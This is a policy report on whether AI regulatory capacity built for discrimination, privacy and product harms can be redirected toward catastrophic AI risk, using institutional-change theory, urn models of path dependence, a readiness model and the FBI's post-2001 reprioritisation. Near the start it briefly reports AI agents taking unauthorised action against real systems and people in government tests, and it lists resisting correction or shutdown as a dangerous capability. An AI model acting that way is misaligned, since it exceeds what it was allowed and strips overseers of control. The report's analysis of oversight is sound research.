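# Can AI regulatory capacity built for other purposes be redirected toward catastrophic risks?

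## What regulatory capacity consists of, and how it can be misaimed

Regulatory capacity is the staff, legal powers, information, money and political standing that let a public body make and enforce rules. Governments have been building it for AI for several years. Some have created new bodies, and many have given the work to existing ministries and supervisors. Much of this work addresses harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination in hiring, misuse of personal data, fraud and unsafe products.

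Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI systems cause, or help someone to cause, mass casualties, very large economic damage or a loss of human control. The concern centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists the capabilities behind it: help toward chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. The paper also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded nineteen events across ten test runs in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems and people.

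A government that has spent years regulating AI to address discrimination and privacy problems may decide that catastrophic risks matter most. It will already have officials, statutes, databases and budget lines meant for other work. It can try to redirect these, which means using them for catastrophic risks instead of building a new body. Whether that works depends a good deal on what the existing capacity consists of.

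### The five components

Lodge and Mennicken (2017), in *Capacity in regulation*, start from the fact that regulators with similar statutory powers perform rather differently, so those powers are a poor guide to what an agency can do. Besides statutory powers, they consider four other components of capacity: the amount and stability of an agency's money; the number and skills of its staff; its ability to obtain, process and pass on information; and its legitimacy, meaning which powers politicians, industry and the public will accept.

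The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, is a fair example of the staffing problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal to enlarge its AI safety unit to 100 full-time posts and the whole team that implements the EU's AI Act to 200. The same paper finds the shortage of expertise especially acute for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. More posts would not fully solve the shortage, because private pay for this kind of talent can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude, as Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for very powerful AI.

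The AI Office does, however, have unusually broad legal powers. It can request information from developers, run its own evaluations of their models, and require them to fix, restrict or withdraw a model. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that eleven had set up a body to evaluate AI. Of these, only the AI Office can act on what its evaluations find, while the others measure and advise.

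Regulators get information through either transparency rules, which require companies to publish it, or reporting rules, which require companies to send it to an agency. California's SB 53 relies mostly on transparency, requiring frontier developers to publish their safety policies. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, best known for export controls, proposed a reporting rule during the Biden administration. It would have required companies building the most advanced systems to disclose the results of internal safety tests and how they protect their model weights, the learned parameters that make up a model. Winter and Bullock estimate the burden at about five companies sending one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

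Funding is one of the easier parts of regulatory capacity to measure. Mint's September 2026 opinion column *AI oversight* puts the AI Security Institute's budget at about £66 million a year and its American counterpart's at $10 million. In October the British government promised the institute a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

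Political standing is the support, or at least the tolerance, that a regulator enjoys among politicians, the public and the firms it watches. The British institute seems to have plenty. The trade association techUK had lobbied for the extra money, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) welcomed the award and called the institute "a genuine source of technical expertise and influence". In the United States, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models, as the government's main institution for frontier safety. A sceptic could fairly discount such praise, because the British institute has no enforcement powers and a company risks little by applauding a tester that cannot stop a release.

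The components do not substitute well for one another. The EU's Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, gives the European Commission strong powers on paper. But according to *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), almost two years passed between the opening of proceedings against the platform X and the first decision that a company had broken the act, because such an investigation takes time, expertise and evidence.

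### When capacity counts as misaimed

Regulatory capacity is misaimed when a government built it for one target and the government, or the analyst, later judges another target more important. This is separate from how well the capacity works. Someone who thinks the gravest danger is an engineered pandemic will call a data protection authority misaimed even if it investigates quickly and fines fairly. Someone who thinks the gravest problem is software that rejects tenants because of their race will say the same about a laboratory that tests whether models can help make pathogens.

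Which regulators count as misaimed therefore depends on how one ranks harms, and people who put present harms first would pick out a different set. Most of the duties that Schwab and colleagues catalogued fall on those who deploy, buy or host AI systems, and few fall on the companies that train the models. A reader worried about catastrophe will think these regulators are misaimed. Schwab and colleagues think the rules "are better understood as distinct design, rather than as a shortfall". They cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who holds that governing deployment is the tractable work for countries without a frontier developer. This view has some merit, since a country that can neither license nor tax a model developer may sensibly regulate the banks that use its models.

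Once a target is chosen, though, whether existing capacity fits it is a question of fact. Financial supervisors in several countries have extended their reporting channels to AI but kept the original triggers. A duty to report fraud applies when there is fraud, so a model's failure does not trigger it by itself. An AI incident that involves no personal data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may not have to be reported at all, whatever its consequences. Someone who thinks fraud is the more urgent problem can still agree that a fraud-reporting channel would miss a model that evaded its developer's controls.

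Capacity can be misaimed without anyone making a bad decision. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 public bodies with some role in governing general-purpose AI. Governments created 31 of them for AI. Another 84 are older bodies that have since acquired a formal AI mandate (the tasks and limits that law or a political superior sets for an agency), and 29 are older bodies that deal with AI without one. Only nine of the 144 are dedicated AI regulators. Most AI capacity therefore inherited its aim from what the host institution was already doing.

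Administrative convenience also influences which measures come first. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI policy in North Carolina, asks why the state's first results were measures that make government AI visible, while people harmed by it still had no route to redress. Part of the answer is that an inventory of AI systems fits an existing office and its reporting routine, whereas a complaint process with real authority needs new staff and legal standing. The order might therefore not reflect officials' priorities.

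The two kinds of target also partly overlap. Schwab and colleagues observe that whether a model can generate sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning. A regulator that wants to prevent such images at the source needs access to the developer and staff who understand how developers train models. A regulator of catastrophic risk needs much the same. An agency's legal triggers can therefore be misaimed while its staff are fairly well aimed, so it makes more sense to assess each component separately than to call a whole government's capacity misaimed.

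### How institutions take on new purposes

Institutions change purpose more often than their founding documents suggest. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, by the political scientists Mahoney and Thelen, opens with the example of the British House of Lords. By the early nineteenth century it was a chamber of hereditary aristocrats, and the Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to eliminate it but never did. A Liberal government curbed the chamber's powers in 1911, a Conservative one added life peers in 1958, and a Labour one removed most of the hereditary members at the end of the century. By 2006 the Lords had become a significant defender of civil liberties. No single reform accounts for the change, which took most of a century.

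Mahoney and Thelen sort gradual change into four modes, and AI policy already offers an example, or a near miss, of each.

Layering means adding new rules while keeping the old ones in force. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own regulators, did this in 2026 when it attached a certification scheme to the AI restrictions it had written into its data protection rules in 2023.

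Conversion means putting existing rules to a new use without changing them. The Biden administration tried this when it based its reporting rule for frontier models on the Defense Production Act, a statute about industrial supply for national defence.

Policy drift occurs when a rule stays the same but its effect changes because circumstances have changed. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, so the drift is hypothetical, but Winter and Bullock note that it would have happened quickly. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying its leading system.

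Displacement removes old rules and replaces them with new ones. Congress would displace the frontier AI laws of California and New York if it passed federal transparency requirements and barred the state ones in the same act. The end of the Biden reporting rule was only a partial displacement, since nothing replaced it.

Mahoney and Thelen argue that which mode occurs depends on whether defenders of the status quo can block change and how much discretion officials have in interpreting and enforcing the rules.

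| | Officials have little discretion | Officials have wide discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can block change | Layering | Policy drift |
| Defenders cannot block change | Displacement | Conversion |

The scheme predicts that if a privacy regulator has a tightly drafted statute and loyal defenders in parliament, a government that wants it to work on frontier models will probably add a duty to the regulator's existing ones. If the statute is loose and the defenders are few, the government can tell the regulator to read its powers differently.

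It is less certain how far the scheme applies to a single agency. *Gradual institutional change*, a review of the book that contains the chapter, notes that the book's case studies are of very large institutions, such as American Social Security and the Suharto regime in Indonesia, and raises the question of whether a state department of human services would behave the same way. The chapter does include a smaller case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which polices discrimination at work. Congress made it weak more or less by design in 1964, but its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts read the law broadly until a weak rule became a strong one. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to stretch an old mandate, but the commission gained force while keeping the same target, which is easier than changing targets.

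Path dependence is the process by which early choices make it increasingly hard to change course, as staff learn one body of law and firms build compliance departments around it. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which switching has become impractical. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect, while Mahoney and Thelen cite research that finds true lock-in rare. Both can be right, because a regime can be hard to change without being locked in.

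Mission drift is an agency's gradual movement away from the purpose it was given. It differs from policy drift, in which the rules and the agency may stay the same. Over decades, the YMCA moved from a mainly religious mission to general community work. Mahoney and Thelen class this as conversion because new leaders within the organization directed the change. The example suggests that an observer may call the same change drift or redirection depending on whether anyone intended it.

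### The question in testable form

Suppose two governments decide on the same day that catastrophic AI risk is urgent. One has spent five years building AI regulatory capacity aimed at discrimination and unsafe products, and the other has built none. Will the first be ready to address catastrophic risk sooner than the second, later, or at the same time?

"Ready" needs a definition that an outsider could check. A reasonable one has an item for each component:

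- staff who can judge a frontier model's dangerous capabilities;
- legal power to demand information and to stop a release;
- reports that actually arrive from developers;
- a budget that covers the work;
- enough political backing to use the powers against a large company.

Existing scorecards help with some of this. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades a country's policy on the oversight body's independence, legal authority, funding and expertise, and on its coordination with other agencies. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) checks for arrangements that anyone can verify, such as a permanent body, a published budget, a public register of the government's own AI systems and a recent inspection report. These are useful signs of general capacity, but a government could satisfy all of them and still be unable to evaluate a frontier model.

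In the baseline case, a government that has "built nothing" has no AI staff, AI powers or AI reporting. It still has police, courts and ministries, and usually financial supervisors, that it can draw on.

Warning time is the interval between the government's decision that the risk is urgent and the moment when it needs the capacity. A six-month head start could be decisive if the warning time is one year, but would matter little if it is fifteen years. The comparison is with a government that built nothing, because a government that has already spent money on capacity for other purposes needs to know what it gained. A government that had aimed at frontier models from the beginning would presumably do better than both, but that comparison is relevant to deciding where to spend first.

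No one can test by experiment whether regulatory capacity can be redirected, and simple comparisons between countries will mislead, because governments that build AI capacity tend to differ in wealth and political interest from those that do not. Causes are hard to separate even within one regime. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* could not distinguish the effect of new laws on misinformation from that of larger enforcement staffs, because both arrived in the same period. Better evidence comes from agencies that were given a new purpose in the past and from the AI bodies now being given one.

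Misaimed capacity is an asset if the government that has it is ready to address catastrophic risks sooner than one that started from nothing, and an obstacle if it is ready later. If both are ready at the same time, the capacity makes no difference. This may differ across the five components, since the experts might be able to start right away while changing the statute takes three years.

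## When early capacity helps: option value and path dependence

The main argument for building regulatory capacity early is that it takes a long time. A government has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share the results, and draft legal authorities that are flexible and lawful. Winter and Bullock expect this to take years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. An unprepared regulator may also hurt industry without protecting anyone.

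Option value is the value today of being able to act later, once more is known. The argument for building capacity early on these grounds has four premises: there is a real chance that within ten years AI will change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did; nobody knows what such systems will be able to do; a technology with that much military significance will end up under some government oversight, whatever anyone prefers; and capacity takes years to build. If all four are true, preparation is useful in many different futures, and if AI progress stalls, the government has mostly lost money. Winter and Bullock favor spending a great deal on preparation. They think even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing is worth funding, because so much depends on the other 5%.

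That step works only if the measures that fail do no harm. A programme that usually wastes money is still worth funding if its rare successes matter enough. This doesn't hold for a programme that usually gets in the way, as misaimed capacity might.

Winter and Bullock limit their argument in two ways. First, they want capacity without heavy rules, at least for now. Their proposals include reporting duties, model evaluations, whistleblower protections and better hiring, but nothing that tells developers how to build a model. Their example of a rule that came too soon is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American attempt to get ahead of home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. Second, they warn that regulatory regimes are hard to change, which is one of their reasons for not committing early.

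So their argument supports hiring people who understand models before anyone knows what those people will find. It does not directly defend misaimed rules, and it does not support licensing recruitment software in the hope that the scheme will someday help against engineered pathogens. A privacy or consumer regulator benefits from the argument only so far as it has the things on their list, though it may well have some of them. Winter and Bullock say that agencies learn to handle sensitive company information through practice. A data protection authority has had plenty of that practice, though it has probably never read the results of a frontier model's safety tests.

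They also consider the objection that a government with regulatory powers will find reasons to use them. They reply that legislatures can oversee regulators, and that reporting duties and evaluations are hard to abuse. This is fair for the measures they propose, but a regulator that can already fine companies for biased software has a power that is easier to abuse and is directed at problems other than catastrophic risk.

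### How early rules can get in the way

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a 2023 post on the web forum LessWrong, makes the opposing case through short stories. In one, an engineer on a company's safety team wants to investigate a new model's capabilities, which she thinks nobody has fully explored. Her manager makes her fix its face recognition instead, because the model has become slightly worse at recognising people with partly shaved heads or facial tattoos. This breaches the equity clauses in a federal agency's rules, which everyone involved knows are out of date, and the company cannot launch without the agency's approval.

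In another story, the same agency keeps refusing computing power to a group that wants to run a harmless experiment on how models work, but approves huge requests from defence contractors. The forms suit the contractors, whom the officials already know.

The author describes these stories as archetypes more than predictions, and fiction cannot show how often such things happen. But the author also points to real parallels in the ethics boards that review academic research and in American environmental law, where exemptions speed up oil and gas projects but leave out many similar renewable ones.

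Rules like the face-recognition one do more damage when a company has a fixed number of safety staff. A company that hires extra people for compliance loses little, but one that gives the approval paperwork to researchers who would otherwise test for dangerous capabilities loses some of that testing, and does so before any government has decided that catastrophic risk is urgent. The second outcome seems more likely in the short run, because governments and companies are competing for the same few experts.

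In the story about computing power, which concerns the agency itself, a character remarks that a bureaucracy has no goals, only procedures. That is an exaggeration, but it suggests why a minister's announcement that an agency will now prioritize catastrophic risks may change little until someone rewrites the agency's procedures.

Winter and Bullock and the LessWrong author all distrust detailed rules written early, but they disagree over whether a government can build regulatory capacity without writing such rules. Most existing AI capacity is not encouraging here, since it sits in older bodies that already had rules to enforce.

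Stix (2021) argues in *Foundations for the Future* that the AI bodies governments set up now will either "constrain or catalyse" what they can do later, because new institutions are hard to change once they exist. Declining to set one up also has lasting effects. She thinks it may be quicker, cheaper and more effective to build a body from scratch than to use time and political goodwill changing an old one. But she observes that governments have often fallen back on existing institutions and legal texts when something unexpected happened, because using them can be faster than developing something new.

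Converting an institution properly takes longer than using it as it stands. In a sudden emergency, a government may therefore turn to a body built for another purpose, whether or not it suits the job, so the government should care about that body's quality even if it plans to build something better.

### Increasing returns, with an urn

Economists use increasing returns to explain why early choices persist. The longer people do something one way, the more they gain by continuing. W. Brian Arthur developed the theory for competing technologies from the 1980s onwards, and *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) applied it to government.

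Arthur named four conditions that produce increasing returns, and a data protection authority could meet all of them. It has large set-up costs, but once it has paid for offices and a case system, one more privacy complaint costs little to handle. It has learning effects, since its investigators get better at privacy cases with practice. It has coordination effects, because when law firms and compliance departments organise themselves around its rules, it becomes more useful for others to do the same. Finally, there are adaptive expectations, since young lawyers specialise in privacy because they expect the work to last, which helps it last.

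An urn can model path dependence. It starts with one red ball, for work on present harms, and one black ball, for work on catastrophic risk. Each ball represents a hire, a rule or a routine. At each step, we draw a ball at random, put it back, and add another of the same colour.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw is two in three. If red comes up again, the chance rises to three in four.

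Now suppose the urn holds N balls and a share s of them is red. Adding one red ball raises the red share by (1 − s)/(N + 1). If the urn holds one ball of each colour, the share rises from 50% to 67%, but if it holds a hundred balls, half of them red, the share rises by only about half a percentage point.

The same is true of a push from outside. Say a government decides that catastrophic risk matters and throws in ten black balls.

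| Balls in the urn, half of each colour | Black share after adding ten black balls |
|---|---|
| 2 | 92% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 50.5% |

Pierson reports Arthur's argument that a given subsidy is more likely to change which technology wins if it comes early. A ministry that wants its regulators to work on frontier models gets less for the same money each year it waits.

The urn settles at a random mix of colours, however, rather than filling up with one. A red draw happens with probability s and raises the red share by (1 − s)/(N + 1). A black draw happens with probability 1 − s and lowers it by s/(N + 1). Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel, so the share stays the same on average. The changes also get smaller as balls are added, so the mix settles. After four draws, the urn is equally likely to have gained zero, one, two, three or four red balls, and the same pattern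 holds for any number of draws. *Path Dependence* (Page 2006) gives 80–20 and 63–37 as examples of possible final mixes.

Page also points out that the order of the draws makes no difference in this urn, though it is commonly read the other way and Pierson uses it to show that sequence is crucial. Three reds followed by a black leave the same balls as a black followed by three reds, and both sequences have a probability of one in twenty. A later push has less effect only because the urn already holds more balls.

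Full lock-in takes stronger feedback. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of the number of its balls. With 60 red and 40 black, the chance of red is 3,600 out of 5,200, or 69%, more than its 60% share. Red's share therefore tends to grow, which raises its chance further, and the urn moves toward a single colour. A regulator would behave like this if its size let it win more than its proportional share of next year's budget, for instance by keeping rival bodies from getting any. Pierson thinks political authority often works this way, because people who hold it can change the rules to get more of it.

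Feedback can also work against early choices. In one of Page's variants of the urn model, each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, and the urn always returns to an equal mix. If every new privacy rule mobilises people who worry about catastrophe, and every win for them mobilises privacy campaigners, early choices will have no lasting effect.

### Why rare lock-in is only partly reassuring

Several scholars think true lock-in is rare. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, whose 1995 critique Pierson discusses, argue that path dependence matters only when someone could have fixed it, and that markets mostly do. If one technology is better in the long run, investors can profit by backing it through its early, unprofitable years.

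Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better government agency or raise venture capital to build one. Agencies rarely face a competitor that will take their customers. It is hard to tell whether they are doing well and harder to tell why. Politicians also have short time horizons, and most political institutions are designed to make change difficult. This seems right, but it shows only that the market's remedies are weak in politics, not that agencies often get stuck.

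Rixen and Viola (2009), in *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence*, argue that researchers diagnose path dependence too freely, and would reserve the term for processes that reinforce themselves from within. By that standard, a privacy regulator is path-dependent if it stays the same because its own success attracts more privacy work, but not if it stays the same because a hostile senator blocks every reform. The distinction matters to a government because replacing the senator would free the second regulator to change but do nothing for the first.

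It is also uncertain whether path dependence can be measured. Jackson and Kollman (2010), in *A Formulation of Path Dependence with an Empirical Example*, turned Page's definition into something researchers could estimate from data, and included a section on whether path dependence is ever detectable.

Theorists of gradual change, such as Mahoney and Thelen, go further and treat institutions as arenas of constant conflict that keep changing even when they look stable. Capoccia, in *When do institutions “bite”?*, accepts much of this but thinks it leaves out how institutions resist change. For example, incumbents who control when a reform is considered can delay it until the public has lost interest, and by then the coalition behind it has often fallen apart. Capoccia is writing about pressure from below, whereas a minister who wants an agency to change may set the timetable herself. But if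 the change needs legislation, whoever controls the legislature's agenda can delay the minister's reform in the same way.

Lock-in is rare, but delay alone can do the damage when the risk is catastrophic. Page distinguishes between history that affects the outcome in a given period and history that affects where things settle in the long run. In his example of the American West, which regions gained people in 1852 depended on where settlers had moved in the preceding years, but people would have reached California eventually with or without the gold rush. Similarly, a regulator could be able to become good at regulating frontier models within ten years and still be useless in the third year, when the government needs it.

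### A model of readiness

A small model, made for this report and not taken from published work, illustrates how much delay would cancel the benefit of having started early. Its numbers are assumptions.

Let L be the number of months a government needs to build catastrophic-risk capacity from nothing. Let t be the share of that work it can skip because existing staff, systems or powers are reusable. Let r be the number of months that resistance adds, whether from retraining, from legal disputes over the new task or from people who want the old work to continue. A government that redirects its existing capacity is then ready after

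(1 − t)L + r months.

Capacity built from nothing is ready after L months. Old capacity helps only if r, the time lost to resistance, is less than tL, the time saved by reuse.

Suppose a government needs 36 months to build capacity from scratch (L = 36), and reusing existing capacity saves 40% of that time (t = 0.4), or 14.4 months. If resistance to redirection adds 6 months, the government is ready after 27.6 months. If resistance adds 18 months, it is ready after 39.6 months, later than if it had no existing capacity to redirect.

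Whether these differences matter depends on the warning time, which nobody knows. One simple assumption is that the chance of the government needing the capacity in the next month stays the same however many months have passed, with an average wait of W months. The chance that the need has not arrived by month x is then e^(−x/W). If the average wait is 24 months, a government that needs 36 months to prepare has a 22% chance of being ready in time. The table gives the same calculation for shorter and longer warnings.

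| Average warning time | From nothing (36 months) | Redirected, low resistance (27.6 months) | Redirected, high resistance (39.6 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5% | 10% | 4% |
| 24 months | 22% | 32% | 19% |
| 120 months | 74% | 79% | 72% |

With low resistance, old capacity adds about ten percentage points to the chance that a government is ready in time when the average warning is two years, and about five when it is one year or ten. A head start helps most when the warning is roughly as long as the building takes, because almost no government is ready with much less warning and almost all are with much more. The loss from high resistance is two or three points at most in every row, because 39.6 months is not much longer than 36. Resistance would have to be far worse for the possible loss to equal the possible gain.

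The model oversimplifies by treating the work as one long queue. Several jobs run at once, and the slowest determines when the government is ready, so the reusable share brings that date forward only when it shortens the slowest job. Suppose a government needs 24 months to assemble experts and 36 to pass a statute. Borrowing experts from an existing regulator could put them in place after 6 months and save 18 months of hiring, but the government would still have to wait until month 36 for the statute.

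The model also treats t and r as separate, though both probably rise with an authority's age. An old, respected authority has more people and systems worth reusing, but also more people who will defend its present work. The urn suggests that resistance grows as routines accumulate, but not whether t or r grows faster.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but the finished model can run on a single cluster of a few chips. A government that waits until a very dangerous model exists therefore has to watch small clusters as well as large data centres, and cannot easily confirm that every copy of the model is gone. Barnett also cites published estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between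 3 and 60 each year.

The capacity may therefore be needed well before a catastrophe, and Barnett sees no reliable way for a government to know when it has reached the last useful moment to act. He recommends cheap steps now, such as tracking AI chips, keeping their production concentrated among a few suppliers and requiring companies to report what their models can do. Even for readers who do not share his interest in halting AI development, this shows a limit of misaimed capacity. An agency that investigates unfair lending software does none of these things, so it does not keep open the option of a halt, however skilled its staff become.

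### When the old body stands in the way of a better one

In the high-resistance case, a government could leave the old regulator to its present work, build a new body and be ready after 36 months, instead of the 39.6 needed for redirection. If a government always has this option, misaimed capacity never slows it down and at worst is no help.

So the pessimistic case requires the old body to be hard to change and also to obstruct its replacement. The old regulator might claim the subject as its own, the treasury might refuse to pay for two AI agencies, or ministers might tell the legislature that a regulator is already responsible for the problem. Suppose this delays a new body by b months. The government is then ready after (1 − t)L + r months or L + b months, whichever is sooner. With r = 18 and b = 12, these are 39.6 and 48 months, so the government's faster option is still the awkward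 conversion, with its 19% chance.

An existing body can also do harm before the government decides anything, by delaying a more suitable one. If, without the old body, a public scandal would have led the government to start a proper frontier-model regulator a year earlier, that regulator would have needed only 24 more months when the risk became urgent. With an average warning of two years, it would have had a 37% chance of being ready, compared with 32% for old capacity with low resistance. In this example, even an easily redirected agency is a net loss if it delays the proper regulator by more than 8.4 months.

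Page also models this with an urn. It starts with ten balls of each colour, and each draw permanently removes a ball until only one is left, which is then drawn every time. The outcome lasts because each choice uses up room that another could have had, even though the process has no increasing returns. Page thinks constraints of this kind, such as a fixed budget, explain many cases that scholars attribute to increasing returns.

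His account of American health insurance, which draws on the political scientist Jacob Hacker, shows how a stopgap can crowd out alternatives. During the Second World War the government capped wages but not benefits, so employers competed for workers by offering health insurance. Unions and employees came to expect it, and the health-care system grew to serve firms, putting individual plans at a disadvantage. The wage controls helped determine how Americans would pay for medical care, though that was not their purpose.

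The clearest attempt to close off later choices in AI policy has been a proposed ban on regulation, rather than an agency with the wrong focus. A provision in a 2025 bill in the US Congress would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI regulation for ten years, without creating a federal regime to replace it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it would probably not have reversed the ban or passed much AI regulation of its own.

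There is less evidence that existing regulators block new ones. The count by Schwab and colleagues shows that governments create new AI bodies even though most bodies in the field are older, so old regulators do not always crowd out new ones. The count cannot show how many more bodies governments would have created, or how much sooner, without the older ones.

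## Staff: moving people and their attention to a new risk

Staff are usually the quickest part of regulatory capacity to redirect, since a minister can reassign fifty investigators to a new unit by memo. How much the government gains depends on the skills and knowledge the investigators bring and on whether they work differently in the new unit.

Some of what an agency already has transfers easily to a new risk. An investigator who knows how to demand documents, interview reluctant employees and preserve evidence for a court can do so at an AI company as well as at a bank. Lawyers and managers can also reuse many of their skills. Someone who already has a security clearance can start on classified material without waiting for a background check. An existing agency also has hiring authority, so with approved posts and a payroll it can advertise for a biologist while a new agency is still waiting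 for its founding law.

Specialist knowledge is harder to redirect. A lawyer who has spent ten years on consent forms cannot judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a virus, and a short course will not change that. Professional habits also last, because people fall back on them when they are busy. Promotion criteria are hard to change in practice because, although a director can rewrite them quickly, the people who apply them were usually promoted under the old ones.

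### Why effort follows what is easy to count

Economists call one source of this trouble the multitask problem. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model (*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, 1991), an employer wants a worker to do several tasks and can measure some of them better than others. Their leading example is a school that pays teachers for test scores. The teachers may work harder, but they may also spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests measure badly. A reward therefore affects how people divide their effort as well as how hard they work.

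Suppose an official at an AI regulator is content to work 40 hours a week for her salary and will divide her time as the ministry asks. She closes one discrimination complaint an hour, and anyone can count the closed complaints. She also tests models for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders cannot easily tell a careful test from a careless one. The ministry values an hour of testing at 3 and an hour on complaints at 1, and asks for 30 hours of testing and 10 on complaints. Her week is then worth 100 to the ministry (30 × 3 + 10 × 1).

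The regulator then offers her $10 for each complaint she closes, to clear a backlog. An hour of testing tires her just as much and earns nothing extra, so she stops testing. The bonus also makes five hours of overtime worthwhile. She now works 45 hours, all on complaints, and her week is worth 45 to the ministry, less than half what it was worth before.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if an unmeasured task is essential and hours are interchangeable between tasks, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus. The proof assumes that people will do a fair amount of work without a bonus, which seems reasonable for most civil servants.

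When hours are not fully interchangeable, the answer depends on how much one task draws from the other. Let B₁ be the value of one more hour on the measured task and B₂ the value of one more hour on the unmeasured one. Let k be the number of hours that leave the unmeasured task when the worker adds one hour to the measured task. If the measurement is exact, their formula for the best bonus per measured hour reduces to

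B₁ − kB₂.

If an hour on complaints is worth 1, an hour on testing is worth 3, and each extra hour on complaints takes 0.2 hours from testing (k = 0.2), the best bonus for complaint work is 0.4. The best bonus is negative once each extra hour on complaints takes more than twenty minutes from testing. If the two tasks help each other, so that k = −0.2, the best bonus is 1.6. So a regulator that takes on a new risk needs to know whether its old work competes with the new work or helps it.

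Few agencies pay by the case, but they have other rewards. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) applies the model to American federal agencies, which Congress can reward or punish through budgets, jurisdiction and unpleasant hearings. Biber predicts that an agency with conflicting goals will do too much of what is easy to measure and too little of what is hard to measure. This can happen even when officials fully share Congress's goals, because Congress cannot be sure that they do and has to judge them by what it can see.

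In principle, an agency could solve this problem by finding better measures, but Biber gives several reasons why it often won't. Some things, such as the beauty of a landscape, are hard to measure. Agencies that pay less than private firms attract people by offering them a mission, and those people may not care about a second one. An agency may also have hired from one profession for so long that its staff see other goals as someone else's job.

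Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which began by managing timber and watersheds. Congress told it in 1960 to manage the forests for recreation, wildlife and grazing as well, and in 1976 added requirements on soil, scenery and species diversity. The service kept increasing its timber output through the 1980s. Biologists began to worry in the 1970s about the spotted owl, which depends on old forest, but the service was slow to collect information about it. Biber acknowledges that congressional committees and President Reagan were pressing for more timber, so habit was only part of the cause.

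On this account, preventing catastrophes is about the worst kind of goal to add to a busy agency, because success means that nothing happens, and nobody can count the disasters an official prevented.

### The FBI after September 2001

The FBI had tried to redirect itself before the attacks of 11 September. In May 1998 its deputy director, Robert Bryant, produced a strategic plan that ranked terrorism and espionage highest and ordinary crimes against people and property lowest. In 1999 the FBI set up a separate Counterterrorism Division. In 2000 the division's head began a programme to grade each of the 56 field offices red, yellow or green on its readiness for terrorism.

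*Spying Blind* (Zegart, 2007) reports that between 1998 and the September 11 attacks, the FBI's counterterrorism spending stayed flat and the number of agents on international terrorism cases fell. About 76% of field agents were still working on criminal investigations unrelated to terrorism.

Zegart puts much of the blame on rewards and habits. The training course for new FBI agents spent 28 of its 680 hours on counterterrorism and counterintelligence. Promotion depended on arrests and convictions, and personnel rules barred analysts from senior posts. Zegart also read the citations for the 92 Presidential Rank Awards, a high honour for federal officials, that FBI staff won between 1992 and 2001. She found that 59% were for criminal work and 15% for counterterrorism and counterintelligence. Within that 15%, four of the five awards up to 1996 were for prevention, compared with two of the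 nine after 1996. The numbers are small, but they show a move away from prevention, the opposite of the direction set in the strategic plan.

The separate division did not solve the problem either, because it did not control the agents. Field office heads decided what their agents worked on, and many ignored the new priorities. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend splitting hard-to-measure work into its own job, but this only helps if whoever runs that job can keep people assigned to it.

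In August 2001 an FBI analyst grew anxious to find Khalid al-Mihdhar, who would become one of the September 11 hijackers. She telephoned a colleague before finishing the paperwork, which she had never done before, but then marked the search "routine", the lowest priority. The New York office gave it to a junior agent who had never led an intelligence investigation. Zegart attributes this to a general belief in the FBI that solving past crimes mattered more than gathering information about future ones.

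The FBI moved staff quickly after the September 11 attacks. Its director transferred more than 500 agents in May 2002. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *FBI Transformation* (2004) that 674 positions had been permanently moved, about 550 of them from drug enforcement. The FBI opened 2,850 counterterrorism matters in the last quarter of the 2003 fiscal year, up from 1,006 in the same quarter of 2001.

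The FBI moved more agents off traditional crime than it had planned. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's audit *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization Efforts* (2005), the equivalent of 6,664 agents worked on traditional crime in the 2000 fiscal year and 4,474 in 2004, a fall of one third. The FBI had planned for 5,753. Most of the shortfall arose because headquarters had told field offices to leave no terrorism matter unaddressed.

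That order worked better than the 1998 plan's ranking. A busy office head can still put today's bank robbery first under a ranking, but not under a rule that someone must follow every lead. Nearly three thousand deaths had also changed how office heads saw the matter, though, and the two effects cannot be separated in the figures.

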